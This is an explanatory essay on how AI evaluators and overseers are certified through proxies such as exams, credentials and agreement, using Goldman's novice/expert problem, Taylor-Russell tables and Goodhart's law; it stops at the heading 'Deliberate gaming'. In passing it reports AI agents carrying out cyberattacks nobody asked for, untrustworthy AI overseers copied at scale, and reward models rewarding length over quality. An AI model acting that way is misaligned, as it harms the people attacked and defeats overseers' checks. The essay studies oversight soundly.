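# Proxy criteria for certifying AI evaluators and overseers

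## Why evaluators are certified by indirect signs

An AI evaluator is a person, an organisation or an AI system that judges the quality, capability or safety of an AI system. Paid raters who compare chatbot answers are evaluators, and so are nonprofits that test new models for dangerous abilities before release. An AI overseer watches an AI system at work and can flag, stop or correct it. Before anyone relies on an evaluator or overseer, someone has to decide that it is fit for the work. It is seldom possible to check whether its judgements are right, so people use indirect signs such as exam results, degrees, benchmark scores, agreement with other judges and financial independence.

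Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced a decision of this kind in 2026, when it wanted outsiders to assess its safety work. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that the company gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. A separate METR review from autumn 2026 suggests how much work it would take Anthropic to check whether METR's verdicts are right. NDTV reported in *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that, to find out how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR worked through internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified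 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

To check that figure, Anthropic would have to redo the analysis, and even that might not settle much. METR explained in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain. People outside the company would find the figure even harder to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, in a statement that ETV Bharat printed in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

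Anthropic could set out in advance the sort of evaluator it wanted. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company asked for expertise in assessing frontier models and for independence, which rules out holding shares in the company or depending on it for money. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, lists the other two requirements: access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. The four requirements do not include a correct verdict, which could hardly be required in advance.

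The *criterion* is the property that a certifier cares about. For an evaluator, this is giving correct verdicts and reporting them truthfully. A *proxy* is an observable property that the certifier uses instead because she expects it to go with the criterion. *Certification* is a decision that someone or something is fit for a role, based on whether the candidate meets stated requirements. Of Anthropic's four requirements, independence is a proxy. Access and freedom to publish are closer to working conditions, since a bad evaluator can have both. Expertise is about as hard to observe as correctness, so it needs its own proxy, perhaps a degree or a list of past projects.

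### Finding the fault and reporting it

The criterion has two parts. *Competence* is the ability to find the fault, and *trustworthiness* is the disposition to report it truthfully. Suppose one evaluator finds 90% of the serious faults in a system and reports half of what it finds, while another finds 45% and reports everything. Both report 45% of the serious faults, so someone who reads only their public reports cannot tell them apart. But the first needs a reason to report what it finds, while the second needs more skill or time.

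Evidence that an evaluator can find faults doesn't show that it will report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly who worked on the state's auditing bills, told Jefferson Public Radio, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, that people in the trade tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." An evaluator in that position could find every fault an examiner had planted in a test, yet might still leave findings out of a report when its next contract is at stake. If anything, a skilled evaluator is better at guessing which findings would lose it the contract.

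SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, assessed OpenAI's Astra model before release and published a disclosure of its working conditions, which NPR describes in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days, but it got four and narrowed the scope of its assessment. SecureBio also noted that, according to a voluntary industry standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The disclosure is good evidence that SecureBio reports awkward facts, but it is no evidence that anyone could find a well-hidden problem in four days.

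A contract can also stop an honest evaluator from making a fault public, and a certifier who looks only at the evaluator's character will miss this. Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, cites a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Under its arrangement with METR, Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. SecureBio, which has a lower tier of access, still needs approval to publish.

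### Goldman's novice

Philosophers discussed the certifier's problem long before AI. Plato has Socrates ask whether a layman can tell a real doctor from a pretender. *Experts* (Goldman 2001), the standard modern treatment, describes a novice facing two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to judge the experts by them, and he cannot become an expert before he has to choose. Goldman asks whether the novice can still have good reason to trust one expert over the other.

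Goldman distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. He defines an expert as someone who holds a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and has the skill to reach true answers to new questions about it. This definition gives a criterion for expertise, and reputation is at best a proxy for meeting it. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have of someone's expertise, and each has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

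1. The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'. The counterpart is the evidence in an evaluator's report, or the written reasons that an AI judge (a language model that grades the outputs of AI systems) attaches to its scores.
2. Agreement from other experts. A certifier may ask whether a second evaluator reaches the same verdict, or whether an AI judge gives the same grades as human raters.
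3. Appraisals by "meta-experts", the people who rate and certify experts, including degrees and other credentials. Here the counterparts are the accreditation of an auditing firm and the qualifications that an employer demands of its raters.
4. Evidence of interests and biases. For an organisation the certifier asks who pays it; for an AI judge, whether its own developer also built the model under test.
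5. Track records. These are an evaluator's past verdicts, in so far as later events have confirmed or refuted them, and an AI judge's answers to questions whose correct answers the certifier already knows.

Arguments are of limited help to a novice because they include many premises that only an expert can check. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something by watching the exchange. If one expert has a rebuttal for every point and the other never manages one, the first probably knows more. He also mentions quick, smooth replies, but these are a weak sign because good debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. This sign is nearly useless for language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right.

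Certifying authorities pass trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the authorities regard as fundamental, so a credential shows a novice that its holder agrees with the certifiers on the basics. If the certifiers are wrong, certification spreads their error. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the real expertise of mental health professionals was doubtful despite their credentials. AI evaluation may have the same problem. Anka Reuel, who studies the field at Stanford, told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. It is hard to see who could judge others' expertise in such a field.

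Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This does not prove that the companies' researchers shaded their results, since companies may also choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs. An interest also does not determine the verdict in a given case. METR has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of AI companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. Yet in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question had been low, but thought it plausible that the models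 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Goldman suspects that track records are the novice's best evidence. It takes an astronomer to predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see whether it happens on the day. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, even a novice who knows no astronomy can conclude that they must know something. Experts verified in this way can then vouch for others or train them, so the value of credentials and agreement as evidence depends on somebody's record of being right.

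The most important verdicts in AI evaluation can rarely be checked against a later event, as a predicted eclipse can. If an evaluator judges a model's risk of catastrophe to be low and no catastrophe follows, the evaluator may have been right or merely lucky. Luck is a poor explanation of success in Goldman's best examples, such as how to land a spacecraft on the moon, because those questions have a great many possible answers. Whether a model is safe enough to release is closer to a yes-or-no question, and an evaluator who always answers yes will have a good record as long as disasters are rare.

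An AI company knows its own models well, so unlike a novice it can compare an evaluator's opinions with its own, as scientists often do when judging each other. But it will then think best of the evaluators who share its mistakes. Everyone else could try to settle the disputed question themselves, but this is unpromising when the experts are much better trained, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* concedes while criticising Goldman's approach.

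### When a second opinion adds something

It is tempting to count heads. If three evaluators say that a system is safe and one says that it is not, surely the three should win. Goldman shows when this goes wrong. Let H be the claim that the system is safe, and let X and Y stand for the first and the second evaluator each believing H. How far their joint opinion should move the novice depends on a ratio: how likely they are both to believe H if it is true, divided by how likely they are both to believe it if it is false. The ratio splits into two factors:

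$$\frac{P(X \wedge Y \mid H)}{P(X \wedge Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X \wedge H)}{P(Y \mid X \wedge \neg H)}$$

The first factor is what the novice gets from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, Y believes H whenever X does, so the second factor is 1 and Y adds nothing. The factor is also 1 if Y goes along with X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false.

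Some invented numbers show how much the second evaluator's independence matters. Suppose the novice starts at even odds that a system is safe, and each evaluator calls 80% of safe systems safe but also 20% of unsafe ones. One favourable verdict multiplies the odds by 4, raising his confidence to 80%. A second favourable verdict from a fully independent evaluator raises it to about 94%. If the second evaluator just copies the first, his confidence should stay at 80%. If she agrees with the first 90% of the time when the system is safe and 60% of the time when it is not, his confidence should rise to about 86%. A second opinion can therefore add evidence even when it is only partly independent.

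Goldman also denies that a novice may presume experts are independent of one another until he learns otherwise, since people in one field often take their views from the same third parties. AI evaluation is a very small field. The head of one nonprofit told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR shares a research centre with staff of AI companies. AI judges can be even less independent of one another, because models that learned from similar data may make the same errors.

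In *When experts disagree*, David Coady grants that siding with the majority is often a bad idea, but he denies that a dependent opinion is always worthless and thinks Goldman's formal proof needs an illegitimate assumption. Some objection of this kind is plausible, because the formula assumes that the novice already knows how reliable X is. If he doesn't, the choice of many sensible people to follow X might be evidence about X's reliability. A certifier would then need to find out how the followers made their choice and whether they had any way of noticing when X was wrong.

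### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and *validity* is the degree to which it responds to the property it is supposed to measure. A thermometer jammed at 37 degrees is perfectly reliable but has no validity, because it gives the same reading whether or not the patient has a fever. A thermometer that wobbles by a few tenths of a degree but rises when the patient has a fever is less reliable but far more useful. Averaging several readings removes most of the wobble but does nothing for the jammed thermometer. Too much wobble also ruins validity, so a certifier needs evidence of reliability, but that evidence alone doesn't establish validity.

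Reliability is an attractive proxy because it is easy to test. An AI judge that gives an essay the same score ten times is reliable, but it may be rewarding length. Similarly, two raters who follow the same flawed instructions will agree with each other, so the second rater's agreement is little evidence that the first is right. The tests that evaluators run on AI systems have this weakness too. A test may give steady results in the laboratory, but Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure such results mean much outside the specific settings of the test.

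### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In September 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic keeps to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Executives of six companies then signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. California enacted standards for organisations that verify AI systems and a registry of evaluators. By November, Amodei was proposing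 to write audits and embedded evaluators into law (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

All this created demand for evaluators before people had agreed on how to tell good ones from bad ones. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, as Reuters noted, so for now the companies under review also decide which proxies count. That may change in California, where the governor has asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit.

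## How much a passed test says about the person or system that passed it

Whoever chooses the proxies, whether an AI company or the state of California, can use a few quantities to work out how much a pass should raise their confidence in a candidate.

- The *validity coefficient*, r, is the correlation between scores on the proxy and scores on the criterion in a given population. To compute it, she expresses each candidate's two scores as standard deviations above or below the average, multiplies them together, and averages the products over all candidates.
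- The *base rate* is the share of all candidates who meet the criterion before any selection.
- The *cut score* is the proxy score at or above which she certifies a candidate.
- The *share certified* is the fraction of candidates who reach the cut score.

An r of 1 means the proxy predicts the criterion perfectly. If r is 0.5 and the relationship is a straight line, candidates who score one standard deviation above the mean on the proxy score, on average, half a standard deviation above the mean on the criterion.

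### The Taylor-Russell tables

In the 1930s psychologists often judged a test by how much it reduced the error in predicting a person's exact criterion score. A common index was 1 − √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between test and criterion scores. This index is only 13% when r is 0.5. Tests for choosing employees and students usually had correlations between 0.2 and 0.5, so they looked almost worthless. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, thought this pessimism unwarranted because employers mainly need to know how many of the people they hire will do the job satisfactorily, and seldom need to predict anyone's exact score.

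Taylor and Russell plot each person as a point on a chart, with test score along the bottom and job performance up the side. A vertical line at the cut score separates accepted people from rejected ones, and a horizontal line separates satisfactory workers from unsatisfactory ones. The employer wants to know what fraction of the accepted people are satisfactory workers. If test scores and job performance follow a bivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in two variables), this fraction depends only on r, the base rate and the share accepted. The tables list it for eleven base rates, eleven shares accepted, and values of r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

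Suppose that half of all candidates for work as AI evaluators are competent, and that a certifier passes the top 20% on an exam with an r of 0.5. The cut score then lies 0.84 standard deviations above the average. A candidate who scores x standard deviations above the average is competent with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r\,x}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. For a candidate who only just reaches the cut score, this comes to 69%. For one who scores two standard deviations above the average, it is 88%. Averaged over everyone above the cut score, it is 78%, the figure in the tables. An exam with an r of 0.3 would give 67%, and drawing lots would give 50%.

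Out of 1,000 candidates, 200 pass the better exam, of whom about 156 are competent and 44 are not. About 344 competent candidates fail, more than two thirds of all the competent ones. A certifier with plenty of applicants may not mind this, but in a field short of evaluators, rejecting so many competent people could do more harm than certifying the 44 who are not.

The certifier may care about how good the certified group is, as well as how many of its members clear the bar for competence. Their average criterion score, in standard deviations above the average of all candidates, is

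$$r \times \frac{\varphi(z)}{s}$$

where z is the cut score, φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point and s is the share certified. With the top 20% certified, the fraction is 0.280 / 0.20 = 1.40. The average certified candidate is therefore 0.70 standard deviations above the average when r is 0.5, and 0.42 when r is 0.3. A perfect exam would give 1.40, so by this measure an exam with an r of 0.5 is half as good as a perfect one. This is a long way from 13%.

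The share of certified candidates who are competent also depends on how selective the certifier can be. With the same exam and the same base rate, 88% are competent if she takes the top 5%, but only 54% are if she takes the top 90%. Taylor and Russell point out that an exam with an r of 0.5 does more good for an employer who takes 20% of applicants than a perfect exam does for one who has to take 65%. If new laws require many AI audits at short notice, certifiers will be closer to the second employer's position, and even a good exam will then do little.

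The base rate matters even more. The following figures from the tables assume that the certifier passes the top 20%.

| Share of all candidates who are competent | Competent among the certified, r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 26% | 35% |
| 20% | 33% | 44% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% | 78% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

If only one candidate in ten is competent, only about a quarter of those who pass the exam with an r of 0.5 are competent, which is still more than double the share among all candidates. If eight in ten are competent, nearly everyone who passes is competent, but mainly because most candidates already were. Taylor and Russell's employer could estimate his base rate by watching his current staff at work, provided that new applicants resembled them. Nobody has comparable records for AI evaluators, so a certifier has to guess the base rate, and her guess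 may affect the answer more than the choice of exam does.

The bell-shaped cloud is also an assumption. Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, made up test and performance scores for groups of 1,000 people to show how much r can leave out. Two of her tests have the same r of 0.65. On one, everyone in the top four of ten score bands succeeds at the job, while low scorers perform anywhere from terribly to very well. On the other, low scorers fairly reliably perform poorly, but many high scorers fail too. A certifier who is mainly afraid of passing bad evaluators should much prefer the first test, but she couldn't identify it from the coefficients. Allred suggests an *expectancy chart*, which takes more data than a single coefficient but directly shows the proportion of people who succeed in each score band.

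### Screening for a rare defect

Competence comes in degrees and may be fairly common. Untrustworthiness is, one hopes, rare, and it makes sense to treat it as something a candidate either has or lacks. Suppose that 2% of candidates are untrustworthy. A screen catches 90% of them and wrongly fails 5% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a candidate who passes is untrustworthy is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.10}{0.02 \times 0.10 + 0.98 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.002}{0.933} \approx 0.2\%$$

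Out of 10,000 candidates, 200 are untrustworthy. The screen fails 180 of them and passes the other 20, along with 9,310 trustworthy candidates. It also fails 490 trustworthy candidates, so only 27% of those who fail are untrustworthy. A fail is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a candidate, but it isn't enough to conclude that the candidate is untrustworthy.

If 2% of candidates are untrustworthy, a certifier whose screen cuts that share by a factor of about nine can truthfully advertise that 99.8% of the candidates she passes are trustworthy. She could advertise 98% if she passed everyone without testing them, so the high figure is mostly due to the low base rate. If half of all candidates were untrustworthy, the same screen would leave 9.5% untrustworthy among those who pass.

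This example also shows that r depends on the population as well as the test. If pass and trustworthy are scored as 1, and fail and untrustworthy as 0, the correlation is 0.48 when 2% of candidates are untrustworthy and 0.85 when half are, though the screen catches the same share of liars and clears the same share of honest candidates in both cases. A high coefficient from a sample with many untrustworthy candidates is therefore little guide to how strongly the test will correlate with trustworthiness in a pool where they are rare.

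The 90% is the most doubtful number here. Estimating it means testing the screen on candidates known to be untrustworthy, and most of these have been caught before. They are probably easier to catch than those who remain hidden. If the screen catches only half of the untrustworthy candidates, they make up 1.1% of those who pass, five times the share at 90%.

The risk also depends on whether the candidates are separate people or copies of one AI system. If a certifier passes 1,000 human overseers who make their decisions separately, she should expect about two to be untrustworthy, and their colleagues may notice. If she passes one AI system that then runs as 1,000 copies, most likely none of the copies will be untrustworthy, but there is a small chance that all of them will be.

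### A proxy for a proxy

So far we have assumed that the certifier knows the correlation between her test and the criterion, but often she knows only how well the test agrees with a second proxy. For example, a benchmark for AI systems may have a correlation of 0.6 with labels from human raters, and the labels may have the same correlation with real quality. These two correlations alone don't establish that a high benchmark score is evidence of quality.

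If one measure correlates positively with a second, and the second with a third, the first and third need not correlate positively. In *The Transitivity Misconception of Pearson's Correlation Coefficient*, Castro Sotos, Vanhoof and colleagues (2009) tested 279 students in introductory statistics courses on this point, some of them with a problem about school grades. Given two positive correlations of equal size (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7), 49% of the students chose an answer implying that the third had to be positive or even large. Only 13% gave a fully correct answer.

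The range of possible values is easy to derive, and *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the proof. Let B be the benchmark score, L the human label and Q the real quality, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Write a for the correlation between B and L, and b for the correlation between L and Q. Then B and Q each split into a part that L predicts and a remainder:

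$$B = aL + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;U \qquad Q = bL + \sqrt{1-b^2}\;V$$

U is whatever the benchmark picks up that has nothing to do with the labels, and V is the part of quality that the labels miss. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and neither correlates with L. The correlation between B and Q is the average of their product. When one multiplies out the two expressions, the terms that pair L with U or V average to zero, which leaves

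$$r_{BQ} = ab + c\,\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

where c is the correlation between U and V. Since c can be anything from −1 to 1, the certifier can be sure only that

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; r_{BQ} \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If a and b are both 0.6, the range is centered on 0.36 and extends 0.64 in each direction, so the benchmark's correlation with quality can lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1. Nobody can narrow this range without further information, because there are variables that reach each end of it.

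What a passed test lets us infer about quality depends on c, and neither of the two known correlations indicates its value. Suppose that raters reward accuracy and polish equally, that the two are unrelated, and that the labels contain some noise. Accuracy and polish can then each have a correlation of 0.6 with the labels. If real quality is accuracy and the benchmark measures only polish, the benchmark and quality both correlate with the labels but not with each other. If polished answers tend to be less accurate, a high benchmark score is evidence of lower quality.

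In a pool where half of the systems are good, a certifier might certify the top 20% on the benchmark. If c is zero, r is 0.36 and about 70% of the certified systems are good. At the lower end of the range, r is −0.28 and only 34% are good, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

*When is correlation transitive* also shows that if one draws the three variables at random, with no direction more likely than another, the third correlation averages ab, the product of the other two. The product is therefore a reasonable first guess for someone who knows nothing else, but a commenter on the post notes that someone who knows what causes the correlations can do better. The product also shrinks quickly as more links are added. Three links of 0.6 give 0.22, and four give 0.13.

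The third correlation is certain to be positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1, as Castro Sotos and colleagues explain, crediting the bound to Langford, Schwertman and Owens. If the two known correlations are equal, each must exceed 0.71, which is rare in fields such as education. Castro Sotos and colleagues also report a case from published data on films. Longer films tended to get better ratings (a correlation of 0.32) and newer films tended to be longer (0.51), yet newer films tended to get worse ratings (−0.15). A certifier can avoid this problem by carefully checking real quality in a sample of systems, even a fairly small one, and comparing the results directly with benchmark scores.

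### Noise in the criterion

A direct comparison has difficulties of its own. Suppose that a certifier wants the r of an exam for evaluators, and asks specialists to grade the verdicts that a group of evaluators gave. The specialists make random mistakes. Their mistakes don't change how far the grades rise with exam scores on average, but they spread the grades out more widely, and this lowers the correlation. The observed coefficient is the true one multiplied by the square root of the grades' reliability. To undo the damage, the certifier divides:

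$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{yy}}}$$

Here r_yy is the reliability of the criterion measure, which she can estimate by correlating two independent gradings of the same evaluators. If r_yy is 0.6 and she observes a correlation of 0.39 between exam scores and grades, the corrected correlation is 0.50.

She should not also correct for noise in the exam. A similar formula can do this, but it gives the correlation that a perfectly reliable exam would have, and she has to certify people using the noisy exam she has.

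The formula assumes that grading errors are random and unrelated to the exam scores. If the specialists know who did well on the exam and grade those people generously, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further. If both gradings share a bias, such as a liking for long reports, they will agree closely, so r_yy will be high and the correction small. The corrected value will then partly reflect how well the exam predicts a tendency to write long reports. Underestimating r_yy makes the correction too large. For example, an observed correlation of 0.5 with an estimated reliability of 0.2 gives a corrected value of 1.12, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

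### Seeing only those who passed

The other distortion arises because candidates who fail the exam rarely do the work, so the certifier doesn't learn how well they would have done it. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. Allred sets it aside by assuming that the employer first hires a group of people regardless of their test scores, which few certifiers will do.

In the first example, the correlation between exam score and performance is 0.5 among all candidates. Among the top 20%, it is 0.26, because their exam scores are bunched together, with a standard deviation 0.47 times that of the whole pool. A certifier who looks only at the evaluators she certified might conclude that her exam is nearly useless, when it has already removed most of the weaker candidates.

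If r_c is the correlation among the certified, and u is the standard deviation of exam scores among all candidates divided by that among the certified, the standard correction is

$$r = \frac{r_c\,u}{\sqrt{1 + r_c^2\,(u^2-1)}}$$

Here u is 2.14, and the formula corrects 0.26 back to 0.50. It assumes that the certifier selected only on the exam score, that the same straight line relates exam score to performance over the whole range, and that performance varies equally around that line at every score. The certifier can't check the last two assumptions because it has no data on those who failed, and both of Allred's tests with an r of 0.65 would violate the last.

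The first assumption also often fails. Suppose the certifier chose her evaluators by reputation and gave them the exam later, and that reputation correlates 0.5 with both exam score and performance. If she took the top 20% by reputation, the exam's correlation with performance among them is 0.38, and the formula raises it only to 0.41, well short of the 0.50 among all candidates. In 2006, Hunter, Schmidt and Le argued that selection in most data sets is indirect in this way and that the usual formula substantially undercorrects. They estimated that earlier analyses had understated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25%.

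Their own method instead assumes that, among candidates with the same test score, whatever the selectors went by is unrelated to performance. *Revisiting Case IV*, a later paper in mathematical psychology, describes this assumption as untestable. It is false in the example, because reputation still predicts performance among candidates with equal exam scores.

Corrections for restriction of range can also go too far. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that researchers had systematically overcorrected, and that hiring methods are considerably less valid than people had thought. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, describes the mistake as correcting samples whose range nobody had restricted, and calls any use of corrected coefficients for selection a dubious practice. That judgment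 seems too strong when the certifier selected on the exam alone and knows the spread of scores in the whole pool. But since experts can disagree about the direction of the error, a certifier should at least publish the uncorrected coefficient next to the corrected one.

The two distortions also combine. An exam with a true r of 0.5 shows a correlation of 0.26 among the certified, and if the reliability of the grades within that group is 0.6, the certifier observes only 0.20. With 50 certified evaluators, a 95% confidence interval around 0.20 runs from about −0.08 to 0.45. After both corrections, the interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.84. The corrections can remove the bias from the estimate, but they cannot reduce the uncertainty. In a field as small as AI evaluation, a certifier of organisations might not find 50 to certify.

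She can run all the AI judges, including those that failed the test, on the same carefully checked cases, usually at little cost. She can then compute r over the whole range, which is better than correcting for range restriction. To do the same for human evaluators, she would have to give real work to some people who failed the exam and check what they did.

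## How the link between a qualification and competence breaks

A certifier measures the correlation between exam scores and good work for one group of candidates and one kind of work, usually before anyone has much reason to train for the exam. Once she relies on the exam, the candidates, the work and the incentive to train can all change. A *correlation shift* is a change in the statistical link between a proxy and its criterion after someone has adopted the proxy.

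The best-known account of such shifts is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimizing for a proxy, by choosing or pursuing high values of it, destroys the proxy's relationship to the goal. The paper distinguishes four variants of this effect.

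- *Regressional*: whoever selects for a high score on an imperfect proxy also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal, such as luck.
- *Extremal*: selection reaches scores so extreme that the relationship seen at ordinary scores no longer holds.
- *Causal*: the person who relies on the proxy intervenes to raise it, and the intervention breaks its connection with the goal.
- *Adversarial*: someone with different goals breaks the connection.

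Two common shifts fit none of the four, because they can happen without any optimization: the candidates change, or the work does.

### New candidates and harder work

Suppose an exam for reviewers of AI systems asks them to recall safety rules and spot violations in short examples. The first candidates are engineers who learned the rules by applying them. That practice raised both their exam scores and their skill, so the scores are good evidence of skill. The certifier then opens the exam to people who learned the rules from a course, or to AI systems that learned them from text. These candidates may score just as well without the practice that made the engineers skilled, so their scores are weaker evidence of skill, even though nobody cheated and the questions are the same.

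A certifier can often predict from candidates' backgrounds that a qualification will stop tracking competence. The change may also show in their answers. If candidates who did well on the recall questions used to do well on the practical ones, but new candidates who do well on recall don't, the new candidates' recall scores probably have a different source. The certifier can then check the real work of a small sample of them.

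The work can also get harder while the exam and the candidates stay the same. An employer might hire reviewers certified to find factual errors in short chatbot answers, and later ask them to judge several hours of an AI agent's work from thousands of lines of logs. In the earlier example, 78% of those who passed the exam were competent. If only a fifth of candidates can do the new work and r falls from 0.5 to 0.3, 33% of those who pass can do it.

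The exam records would not show this, because the same people get the same scores and 20% of them still pass. The signs appear in the work, when certified reviewers disagree with each other more often or serious faults come to light in systems they approved. The certifier can also compare the cases in her exam with last month's cases, which takes little effort and may help her notice the problem earlier.

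Manheim and Garrabrant's model doesn't cover either shift. It treats the goal as a fixed function of the state of the world, and a person who uses the proxy only chooses which states to allow. If the work changes, so does the goal. A certifier who guards only against Goodhart's law could therefore miss both shifts.

### Selecting too strictly

Random error in a proxy is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus a normally distributed error, so people with very high scores tend to be both highly competent and lucky.

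Luck matters most when the certifier picks a few winners from many candidates. A developer might write 100 versions of the instructions for an AI judge, test each on 200 questions and keep the best. If every version is right 80% of the time on average, and their errors are independent, the best one will score about 87% by luck alone. It should fall back to about 80% on 200 fresh questions, and a drop like this suggests that luck raised the first score. A retest can reveal this kind of random error, but not a bias that the judge shares with the answer keys to both sets of questions.

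When scores on a human exam correlate with competence at r = 0.5, the top 1% of candidates average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in score but only 1.33 in competence. Within this group the correlation is just 0.18, so ranking its members by score is little better than ranking them at random. Strict selection still helps, since the top 20% average only 0.70 standard deviations above the mean in competence.

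Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, using Bayes' rule. I see no conflict between these claims, because a certifier cannot remove the noise but can work out how much to discount a high score. Strictly speaking, the link between score and competence has not changed, and only someone who took the scores at face value will be disappointed.

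Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect depends heavily on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Goodhart's law is weak if the errors are normally distributed, but if very large errors are common enough relative to very large values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

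Suppose the exam takes its cases from real audits, and 1% of candidates have read the published reports. This adds three standard deviations to their scores but nothing to their competence. The correlation r between score and competence falls only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48. But these candidates make up almost 80% of those who score more than three standard deviations above the average for candidates who haven't read the reports. The average competence of this top group is 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.97 for candidates who score between two and three standard deviations above that same average. A certifier would therefore do better, on average, to choose from the lower-scoring group.

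Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a change in regime, because a different process produces the scores at the top. In their other kind of extremal failure, *model insufficiency*, the process is the same everywhere but the certifier has described it too simply. Evaluators who report 20 faults in a system may well be more thorough than those who report 10. If the certifier assumes that thoroughness keeps rising at the same rate with the number of faults, she will rate an evaluator who reports 400 as outstanding, though most of the 400 are probably trivial.

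An expectancy chart can reveal both kinds. The warning sign is that candidates in the top score band perform no better than those in the band below. Few candidates reach the top band, so the certifier needs to check an unusually large share of them.

### Raising the score directly

So far the certifier has only chosen among existing candidates. Causal Goodhart occurs when she tries to raise their scores without improving whatever used to produce high scores.

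Competent reviewers might tend to keep careful notes, for example, and examiners might give marks for them. If the certifier then gives every candidate a template, everyone's notes look careful and everyone's marks rise, but the marks no longer depend on competence. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intervention on an *intermediary*, something between the goal and the metric. If the certifier instead added ten marks to some candidates' scores, she would be manipulating the metric itself.

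The link can also break when someone acts on a cause shared by the qualification and competence. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated scores. If the teacher trains general test-taking skill, students stop differing in something that affected both scores, so the correlation is likely to fall. They note that this need not make the overall outcome worse. Likewise, if a course makes every reviewer competent, exam scores will no longer distinguish good reviewers from bad ones, because there will be no bad ones.

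AI evaluators can fail in this way too. A *reward model* scores another model's outputs so that developers can train that model towards higher scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which informative answers tend to be long and good, so the reward model learns to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

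A causal failure can be recognized when scores rise but an independent measure of competence that nobody trained for stays the same. A certifier who starts a training program should therefore exclude at least one such measure from the training.

### Deliberate gaming

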